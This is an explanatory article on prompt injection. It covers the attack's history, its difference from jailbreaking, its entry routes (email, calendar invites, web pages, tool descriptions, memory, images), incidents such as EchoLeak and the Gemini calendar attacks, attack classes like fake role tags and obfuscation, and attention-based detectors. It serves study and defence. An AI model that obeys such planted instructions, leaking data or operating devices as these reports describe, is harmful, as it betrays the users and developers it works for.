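# Prompt injection: how instructions hidden in input take over language models, and what limits them

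## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model should only read, translate or summarise, and the model carries them out as though they came from the person it is working for. The instructions can be in an email, a web page, a CV, a code comment or the lettering in a photograph. Attackers need little technical skill because they write the instructions in ordinary language.

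Security researchers first noticed the flaw in 2022, and it has persisted through several generations of models. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel still called the flaw an unsolved problem of architecture. Fogel contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses.

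### Tokens, roles and tools

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. It can process only a fixed maximum number of tokens at a time. This limit is called the context window, a term people also use for the text currently in it. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents must all fit within the limit. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts of the history, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave.

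Chat software arranges the contents of the context window as a list of messages, each with a role that shows where it came from. OpenAI uses five roles: system (text from OpenAI itself), developer (text from the company that builds the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (output from other programs). Many developers call the first two together the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation and that users typically never see. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can have its own role.

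The software puts special markers, called role tags, around each message to show where it starts and ends. The application sets the role, not the model, so a tag is only as informative as the application makes it. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users but also as a "catch-all" for data that somebody wants to give the model. Developers can also send messages under the assistant role that no assistant wrote.

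A tool is a program that the model can use, such as a search engine, an email client or a command line. A system or developer message lists the available tools and the format for requesting each one. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in that format, known as a tool call. The surrounding software runs the program and appends the result to the conversation under the tool role. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and this repeats until it marks its turn as finished. A model in such a loop is an agent, at least by the definition that the software developer Simon Willison settled on after crowdsourcing 211 definitions. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

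### A harmless example

Suppose Ana asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a colleague. The colleague writes that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday and that everyone should bring budget figures. Underneath, the colleague has added a line asking any AI assistant that reads the message to end its reply with a joke about penguins.

A good summary covers the meeting and the figures, and might also mention that the message contains an odd request for a joke. If the summary instead ends with a joke about penguins, the colleague has carried out a prompt injection, because neither Ana nor the company that built the assistant asked for a joke.

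The joke would have been the right response if Ana had typed the same sentence herself, or if she had told the assistant to do whatever the message asked. OpenAI's written rules cover all three cases. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone who does have authority delegates it. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully match these rules. Because the fault lies in the source of the instruction, a filter that looks only at the wording has little evidence for detecting the attack.

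Ana's colleague used *indirect* injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the assistant will later read. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as possible carriers. In *direct* injection, the attacker types to the model. For example, a visitor to a translation website might paste in a sentence telling the model to write a poem instead of translating, and get a poem. The victim here is the developer, whose instructions the visitor has overridden, while the victim of indirect injection is usually the user.

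Two cases help clarify what counts as prompt injection. In June 2024, someone building a demonstration chatbot loaded it with the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it for the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil. Its search step had retrieved release notes in which Willison showed how to give a model that role, and the model adopted it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the subject, calls this an accidental indirect injection, since nobody meant any harm. In August 2026, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction about an attack on Anthropic's Claude through a website. The attack had worked, but it was not prompt injection in the classic sense because the model never followed instructions from the site.

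### How it differs from jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its own safety rules, for instance by getting it to explain how to make napalm. Willison argues that an attack is prompt injection only if it involves concatenation, the joining of a developer's trusted prompt and a stranger's untrusted text into one input. The penguin joke meets this condition, though it breaks no safety rule. Someone who talks a model with no developer prompt into giving a napalm recipe has jailbroken it but has not used prompt injection.

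The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters to anyone buying protection, because Willison warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks may block a request for napalm instructions but miss an instruction in an email to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The filter is trained to detect attempts to get forbidden material. The email instruction contains no such material and resembles requests that office workers make every day.

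In practice, prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection. An attacker can also deliver a jailbreak indirectly. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found in *Not what you've signed up for* that the same kind of text worked when it reached the model through a web page.

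Usage is also divided. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This simplifies the taxonomy, since both attacks work through crafted input, but it puts attacks carried out by the user in the same category as attacks that target the user.

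### Where the idea came from

The first reports of prompt injection date from the spring of 2022. Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May and later published the correspondence in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days after the private report, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, publicly asked whether something like a "prompt-injection attack" would work on services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

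The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022. On the 11th, Riley Goodside posted demonstrations in which GPT-3 had to translate an English text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation task and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside expanded the prompt to warn that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and added a variant that made the model print the developer's own prompt. Willison later credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term four months before that post.

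In these demonstrations the attacker was the person typing, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks in which someone else wrote the hostile text. By early 2023 companies were connecting models to search engines and mailboxes, so a model answering one person's question would read pages written by many others. The researchers built mock applications on OpenAI models, with tools for searching, opening web pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and Bing Chat, by hiding text in a page open in the browser beside it.

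The planted text steered the model in the mock applications and in Bing Chat, and in most cases the model kept following it for the rest of the session. With Copilot, the injections worked in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These demonstrations, mostly of single conversations, show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. They expanded the list of possible attackers to include anyone able to put text where a model might read it.

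### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A careless programmer might paste whatever a visitor types straight into a command, for example a username into a command that looks up that user. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username early and add a second command, such as one that deletes the whole table, and the database will run both.

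Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately. The database never treats the username as part of the command, whatever characters it contains. In September 2022, Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections in the input still worked. By April 2023, he had concluded that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time. Role tags label the parts of a prompt, but the model receives tags and text together as one sequence of tokens, not through separate channels.

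The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is harmful. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many professionals with web security experience assume the two attacks are alike. They may then expect a similar fix. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, but a language model only predicts the next token. Current models, in the NCSC's words, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

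David C also compares a language model to a *confused deputy*, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf, much as a visitor might get a company clerk to sign a document by slipping it into a pile. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". The advice to organisations is therefore to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

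David C writes for the NCSC that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. This forecast is based on how current models work, and a different architecture might change it. The practical advice does not depend on the forecast, because nobody has the equivalent of a parameterised query today. David C also recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting them, and fears that the same thing is now happening with language models.

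### Measuring success

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack, or the weakness of a defence, as an *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 100 emails like the one to Ana produce seven penguin jokes, the rate is 7%.

The figure means little without the number of tries the attacker gets. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

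1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in a hundred. A product that resists 99 attacks in 100 may therefore offer little protection to a company whose agents read thousands of messages a day.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores a sentence once may well ignore it every time, so repeating it helps the attacker less than the formula predicts, while learning from each failure and rewriting the text helps more. In a 2025 test of published defences that Willison cites, one defence let through 28% of a fixed set of attacks but 99% of adaptive attacks, which the testers had revised to get past it. A 1% gap can be acceptable in a defence against random faults, but attackers search for it, which is why Willison treats stopping 99% of attacks as a failing grade in security.

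### What tools change

The harm an injection can do depends on what the application can do, which a success rate does not measure. If the application can only translate, the worst result is a silly or misleading translation, and a reader may notice before acting on it. If the application has tools, the output can be a tool call, which the software carries out. OpenAI warns that some calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. According to David C, the impact of an injection is then the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools.

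Tools also add text to the context window, such as search results and opened messages, and a stranger may have written it. An agent can encounter a planted instruction halfway through a long task, with access to its user's mailbox and nobody watching the intermediate steps. The attacker does not have to plan those steps in advance. In one Bing Chat test by Greshake and colleagues, the planted text gave the model a goal but no method, and the model devised its own persuasion strategy over several turns.

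The same researchers gave a mock email assistant the ability to read mail, look up contacts and send mail. A single incoming message made the assistant look through the address book and forward that message to people whose own assistants might read it next.

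## How hostile instructions reach a model

Any text that enters a model's context window can carry hostile instructions. The mock email assistant that Greshake and colleagues built took them from an incoming message. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) summarised in *SoK* how several vendors rank the sources of this text. The developer's prompt ranks high, the user's message ranks in the middle, and outside material such as web pages and uploaded files has no authority, as in OpenAI's rules. An attacker cares more about which sources strangers can write to and what the model can do after reading them.

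### The entry routes

Anyone who can use an application can write to it through **the user's message**, and on a public website that means anyone at all. The model may answer or use any tools the developer has connected. In November 2024, someone got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. Users can also enter a stranger's text without noticing, for example by clicking a link that fills in the message box. Direct attacks are a minority of the well-known cases. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and only three of them began with a direct prompt or message.

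**Web pages** can carry instructions from anyone who publishes one or comments on someone else's. Search chatbots, browser assistants and coding agents looking for documentation all read web pages, and one page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. A browsing agent may be logged in to the user's accounts and able to fill in forms. A page's author can hide text from people, for instance by matching its colour to the background, and the software will still pass it to the model.

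An attacker usually needs only an address to put text in someone's **email or calendar**. Assistants read this text when the user asks about the inbox or the day ahead, and some can then send messages, change appointments or open other applications. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may not require any input from the user.

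**Documents** come from colleagues, customers and job applicants. In 2025 researchers showed that text entered in a public sales-enquiry form could make Salesforce's AI agent leak customer records. They could collect the records at a web domain that Salesforce still trusted, although its registration had expired and anyone could buy it for $5. **Code repositories** are at least as exposed, because anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project. Coding agents read issues and source files, and can often edit code and run commands. The security company Trail of Bits showed that an issue could make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor that passed human code review. Coding assistants were the target in seven of the 21 cases that Brodt and colleagues date to 2025 or January 2026.

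An agent chooses its tools by reading **tool descriptions**. The developer writes most of them. But many agents also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and whoever runs the outside server writes those tools' descriptions. Under MCP, applications should distrust these descriptions by default, but the model still has to read them to use the tools, and it may hold private data at the same time. In April 2025, a demonstration with a malicious server extracted users' conversations.

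Some assistants keep a **stored memory** between conversations, such as "memories" in ChatGPT. Both users and the assistant can add notes, so an injection that arrives by another route can make the assistant save one. The software then includes that note in every later conversation, whatever the subject, and the model reads it with whatever tools are available at the time. A hostile document in an archive is likely to affect fewer conversations, because the model sees it only when a search retrieves it.

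**Images** can contain text, so anyone who supplies a photograph, a screenshot or a street sign that a robot sees can add text to the model's input. In October 2023, text hidden in an image changed the answers of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. An agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots can act on such text by clicking and typing. Researchers have also put instructions into audio.

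### What injected text relies on

In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a classification of injected text. They held the attacker's request fixed, identified six other things about the text that an attacker could change to make the model comply, and made each one a class. The classes don't depend on the entry route or the attacker's goal.

The researchers then labelled two sets of attack templates, and a template could belong to several classes. One set contains 4,663 templates from 13 public benchmarks. The other is a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its defences.

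| Class | What the attacker relies on | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | A command, either plain or disguised as a step in the user's task | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Formatting that imitates a trusted source, such as a fake role tag | 35% | 76% |
| Social engineering | A reason to comply, such as a claim of authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | A role, game or fiction in which the request seems acceptable | 14% | 4% |
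| Output coercion | A demand about the form of the reply, such as a ban on refusing | 8% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | Wording or encoding that the model can read but a filter may miss | 5% | 69% |

A language model assigned the labels, which closely matched those the first author gave to 300 templates by hand. The figure for instruction manipulation is 99% partly because every injection contains an instruction by definition. Contestants who faced working defences disguised the source and wording of their text far more often than benchmark authors did, so a product that does well on a benchmark may have been tested against few attacks of the kind it will face.

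The percentages count what attackers tried, which may differ from what works. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar contest succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 attacks on real products, disclosed between 2024 and 2026. None used more than three classes, and in many of them the decisive trick was how the instructions were delivered, such as by hiding text from human readers. PIAtlas deliberately excludes delivery methods. Damianakis and Psounis describe the six classes as a working approximation. They compared the classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class.

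### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal company data by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack from start to finish.

The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, and its instructions seemed meant for the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. It put sensitive details into a web address in its reply, and the chat window contacted that address automatically.

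Microsoft had two more safeguards, a filter to remove outside links from replies and a list of sites that the chat window could contact. The filter missed the link, and a Microsoft service on the list then passed the request on to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything, although they do have to use Copilot.

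Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and reported no known attacks on customers. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment of "Exploitation: none" from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

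Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which an injection extracted data from an AI product in real use. That claim is doubtful, because Brodt and colleagues list earlier demonstrations against Bing Chat in 2023 and Slack's AI assistant in August 2024. EchoLeak still shows that an attack can pass several independent safeguards in a widely used product.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the attack. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

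### The calendar-invitation study

EchoLeak stole information, but Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that injections could also operate household appliances. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts.

The attacker's main tool was a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send one, but the victim's settings determine whether it appears in the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues point out that a spouse, boss or former friend may already count as a known sender.

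The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. At the time, Gemini had a central model that made plans and specialised agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Google did not let one agent start another, but the calendar agent passed the event titles to the central model, which could start any agent. In one recording, the user thanks Gemini for reading out the events, and Gemini then opens the apartment's windows. In other scenarios, it turned on a boiler, deleted an appointment and read abuse aloud. On an Android phone, it joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video of the user.

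The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. The rating combines the possible damage with a likelihood score, which is higher when an attacker needs less skill, equipment and preparation. It does not account for how many people attempt such attacks, so it cannot be used to predict how many users will suffer one.

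Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections. In a statement, it called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. The researchers estimated that measures like Google's would reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

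### Injection as the first of seven stages

Nassi, Brodt, Feldman and the security writer Bruce Schneier later argued that "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for attacks like these. They call the hostile text *promptware*, by analogy with malware, and treat injection as the first stage of a *kill chain*, a security term for the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. The table combines the stages they describe with the defences they review.

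| Stage | What happens | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context window | Filter incoming text, or fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse | Train the model against such attacks, or require several models to agree |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which files and tools it can reach | Limit what it can discover |
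| Persistence | The text survives in memory, email or documents | Ask the user before saving a memory, and scan or reset stored data |
| Command and control | The model fetches new orders from the attacker | Prevent persistence, or stop the model from fetching untrusted text |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or people | Give each step only the tools it needs, and detect messages that copy themselves |
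| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, spends money or runs code | Require confirmation, isolate risky actions, and plant decoy data that triggers an alarm |

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a shorter article with the same title as the paper, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) advise defenders to assume that the first stage will succeed and to stop the attack at a later stage. This advice suits the calendar attack, which a confirmation request could have stopped before the windows opened. It helps less against reconnaissance, for which the paper reviews no specific defence.

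Attackers can also skip stages. An email assistant already sends emails as part of its job, so an attacker who wants it to send one may not need a jailbreak. Command and control within the model appears in only two of the 36 cases. Attackers who can make an agent run code have usually installed conventional malware instead, after which defences around the model no longer contain them.

Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks have become more elaborate. None of their three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages, while 22 of the 33 later cases reached four or five, and none went beyond five. They chose the 36 cases for their prominence, and most are demonstrations by researchers. The trend therefore shows what has become possible in real products, but it is weak evidence about what criminals do.

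### Attacks observed in 2026

Two large studies have searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one in 78,000. Some were attacks, and others were attempts by site owners to keep AI agents away or restrict what they did.

In April 2026 Google published the results of its own search. It looked for common phrases, used Gemini to classify the results and then had people check them. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business or warnings to AI agents to stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google judged those meant to delete files unlikely to work. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not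 publish the underlying counts. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and the archive it searched excludes email and most social media.

Companies have also tried to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026), which sells security software as well as AI assistants, found more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies in 14 industries had put behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. These counts of attempts do not show how many assistants changed their recommendations.

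*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security vendor Zscaler documented two campaigns aimed at agents. One used fake software documentation to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tried this page on 26 models in its own test environment, four made the payment. The pages were real attacks, but the report identifies no agent that paid outside the test.

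The strongest evidence of actual harm involves Cline, an AI coding tool. Its developers used a language model to sort issues in their public repository. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack that model through an issue's title. Eight days later, someone used a compromised access token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which remained available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer, without the user's consent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the release contained no malicious code.

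The evidence that prompt injection made this possible is less direct. The blog post that LWN quotes says the attacker obtained the token through an injected issue title. *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from the security vendor Snyk, also attributes the release to the flaw Khan had published, but a report title in the AI Incident Database calls the method "suspected". Khan denies testing the attack on Cline's own repository and reports using a copy.

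## Why a transformer does not keep instructions apart from data

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer applies the same operations to every token in the context window, whether the token came from the developer, the user or a stranger's email. Training can teach the model to treat these sources differently, but the standard design does not force it to.

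### From messages to a single sequence

When Ana asks for a summary of her colleague's email, the software joins the developer's instructions, her request and the email into one sequence, with role tags between them. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide such an input into formatting (including the tags), instructions and data. The instructions can be split up, because some developers repeat the task after the data.

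The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. In the small open model Qwen3-4B, each vector has 2,560 numbers. The token "joke" starts with the same vector in Ana's request as in the email. Role tags have vectors too, so a tag is one more item in the sequence, and it can affect other tokens only through the calculations that follow.

Qwen3-4B does those calculations in 36 layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its results to the vector. After a few layers, the vector for "joke" also carries information about the words around it, and perhaps about the tag before it.

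The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position in the sequence, so the planted line about penguins can change Ana's summary only if information from it reaches that position. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions.

### The attention formula

Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. Each head has its own learned settings, and its calculation is

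Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per token. The head makes the rows by multiplying each token's current vector by three sets of learned numbers.

- *Q* contains the **queries**. A token's query determines which other tokens it will take information from.
- *K* contains the **keys**. A token's key determines which queries it matches.
- *QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key. For each pair, the head multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high score for a good match. (The ᵀ means that *K* is turned on its side so that the multiplication works.)
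- *d* is the length of a query or key. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long.
- **softmax** turns one token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight for a score *s* is *e*^*s* divided by the sum of *e*^*s* over all the scores.
- *V* contains the **values**, the information that tokens pass on. Each token receives an average of the values, using the weights from the softmax.

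Models that write text from left to right also use a mask, which sets each token's attention weight on all later tokens to zero. The mask depends only on position, so no wording in the input can get around it. The standard attention formula has no similar rule based on where a token came from.

Here is a toy example with four tokens and *d* = 4. Suppose the last token's query is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key for "summarise" in Ana's request is (2, 1, 1, 0). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 2. The three tokens from the email score 0, 0 and 1. The colleague then rewords the planted line, and the new context gives "joke" a key that matches the query better, with a score of 3.

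| Token | Writer | First score | First weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| summarise | Ana | 2 | 61% | 2 | 25% |
| Friday | Colleague | 0 | 8% | 0 | 3% |
| budget | Colleague | 0 | 8% | 0 | 3% |
| joke | Colleague | 1 | 22% | 3 | 68% |

For the first set of weights, *e*² is about 7.4 and the four terms add up to about 12.1, so "summarise" gets 7.4 / 12.1, or 61%. After the rewording, the total is about 29.5, so "summarise" gets only 7.4 / 29.5, or 25%. Ana's request has not changed, but its share falls because the weights must add up to 100%.

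The arithmetic does not use the "Writer" column. If Ana had typed "joke" and it had scored 3, it would still have received 68%. The source of a word can matter only indirectly, by affecting the vectors from which the head makes queries and keys. For example, training might give text after a tool tag keys that match queries poorly. That would be a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that outweighs it.

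The example is much simpler than a real model, which has hundreds or thousands of heads, no single one of which determines the reply. The formula shows that the standard design lacks a barrier, but it doesn't rule out adding one. Some researchers are trying to do so, for instance with the learned attention gates in *Heads of Security* (2026) or with separate starting vectors for instructions and data.

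### What instruction tuning adds

The formula explains how the planted line can reach the last position, but not why the model would respond with a joke. After its first stage of training, a language model mostly continues text. Given a question, it might write an answer or add five more questions, as if writing an exam paper.

Developers turn the model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes as training on pairs of instructions and desired outputs. People write some pairs and language models generate others. The pairs seem to add little knowledge. Studies summarised in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that tuning mostly changes style and connects instructions to what the model already learned.

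The result is a general tendency to act on text that reads like a request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models acquire this tendency even when trained on responses alone, without instructions. Models trained only on narrow material such as poetry or computer code still produced a recipe when asked for one. This helps developers, who cannot write an example of every possible request. But the same tendency can also lead a model to act on requests in new places, such as the middle of an email.

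Some of the habit of responding to instructions exists before tuning. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared LLaMA, an early open model, with two tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Adding an instruction to a sentence changed the attention weights in all three. In the deeper layers, the change faded in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned and untuned versions of three newer models on prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned. Tuning mostly strengthened or weakened attention heads that were already involved, rather than bringing in new ones. The prompts contained no injected commands, so this is only indirect evidence about injection.

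Developers then have to restrict the habit by role, using training examples in which the same words call for different responses depending on their source. Mistakes can also happen without an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) points out that real failures often come from harmless text that resembles an instruction, such as a to-do note or a formatting hint.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which instruction tuning appeared to reduce compliance with injected instructions, so it would be too simple to blame tuning for prompt injection. A tuned model is better at following both the developer's instructions and the attacker's, so the outcome depends partly on how clearly the developer's instructions are written.

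Qin and colleagues found this pattern when they estimated how well six models resisted injections, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a bare task description, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.42 and the largest 0.21. When the developer's prompt repeated the task and included an explicit safety rule, the smallest scored 0.52 and the largest 0.84. The scores come from a classifier's predictions, but they ranked combinations of model, task and prompt almost exactly as measured attack success did. Gemma2-2B, a model from another family, resisted fairly well even with the bare description, so size is not the only factor.

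### Attention moves to the injected instruction

Researchers can record every attention weight during an attack on an open model, which anyone can download and run. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much weight the last token of the input put on the original instruction. In Llama 3 8B, certain heads put much less weight there when the data contained an injection, and the weight moved to the injected instruction. The paper calls this shift the distraction effect. It was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

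They turned the effect into a detector. They took 30 harmless sentences, made a second version of each with a simple injection added, and looked for heads whose weight on the original instruction clearly separated the two versions. A head qualified if its average for the harmless sentences exceeded its average for the attacks even after they moved each average four standard deviations towards the other. In Llama 3, about 0.3% of heads qualified, or roughly three out of 1,024. The detector averages the weight these heads put on the original instruction and rejects the input if the average is too low. It needs no extra run of the model, because the model computes the weights anyway.

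Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two sets of short attacks, across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (learned numbers). Prompt-Guard, a classifier from Meta that uses only the text, scored 0.97 on one set and 0.75 on the other.

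Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads would work on other kinds of data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on the same five models and confirmed the result for short attacks, with an average of 0.97. The average fell to 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts injections in the tool results of agents doing office and banking tasks. In these long, structured tool results, the weight on the user's task was about the same with and without an attack.

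In one model, about 42% of attention heads put a larger share of their weight on the user's task during an AgentDojo attack, the opposite of the distraction effect. Attention Tracker ignores these heads by design. Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that uses them, and it scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo but only 0.62 after training on the original short sentences. They had 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a developer using this kind of detector to protect an agent would probably need training examples from that agent's own work.

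These measurements show that attention shifts when an injection is present, at least in short inputs, but the shift could be a side effect of something else. A large attention weight also does not guarantee a large influence, because the head multiplies the weight by a value, which may contain little that affects the reply.

### A new task leaves a trace in the activations

A model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used them to look for what they call task drift, a departure from the user's task caused by outside text. They recorded the last token's activations after the model had processed only the user's task and again after it had also processed a document, then subtracted the first set from the second. A linear classifier, known as a probe, learned to recognise the differences that an injected instruction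 produces.

The researchers built more than 500,000 examples and tested six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on harmless instructions, such as trivia questions placed in an encyclopedia paragraph, and tested them on jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.99. On one model, a probe scored 0.996, compared with 0.974 for Prompt-Guard and 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

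A probe could reach such scores just by recognising question words or a change of subject. To test this, the researchers compared two kinds of document. One told the model to answer a question, and the other contained the same question as ordinary prose, followed by its answer. Probes on two early layers scored 0.62 and 0.58, little better than chance, but probes on the later layers still scored about 0.99. The later layers therefore seem to represent whether a sentence works as a command, not only which words it contains.

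It is less clear whether the signal reflects what the model will do. In one test, the model summarised old chat logs full of other people's requests. When the researchers told it more firmly to ignore those requests, the signal weakened until the logs looked like clean text. But among the injected documents, the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model had carried out the injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that they do not know what the activations really capture. Their method can detect an instruction in outside text, but it does not show whether the attack has worked.

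Probes may also learn features of their training data. On a private set of about 13,000 more varied examples, the score fell to 0.934, then recovered to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Kawasaki and Lee trained a simpler probe, which used only the last layer's activations and subtracted nothing. It usually did well on the kind of data it had trained on but averaged 0.58 on other kinds.

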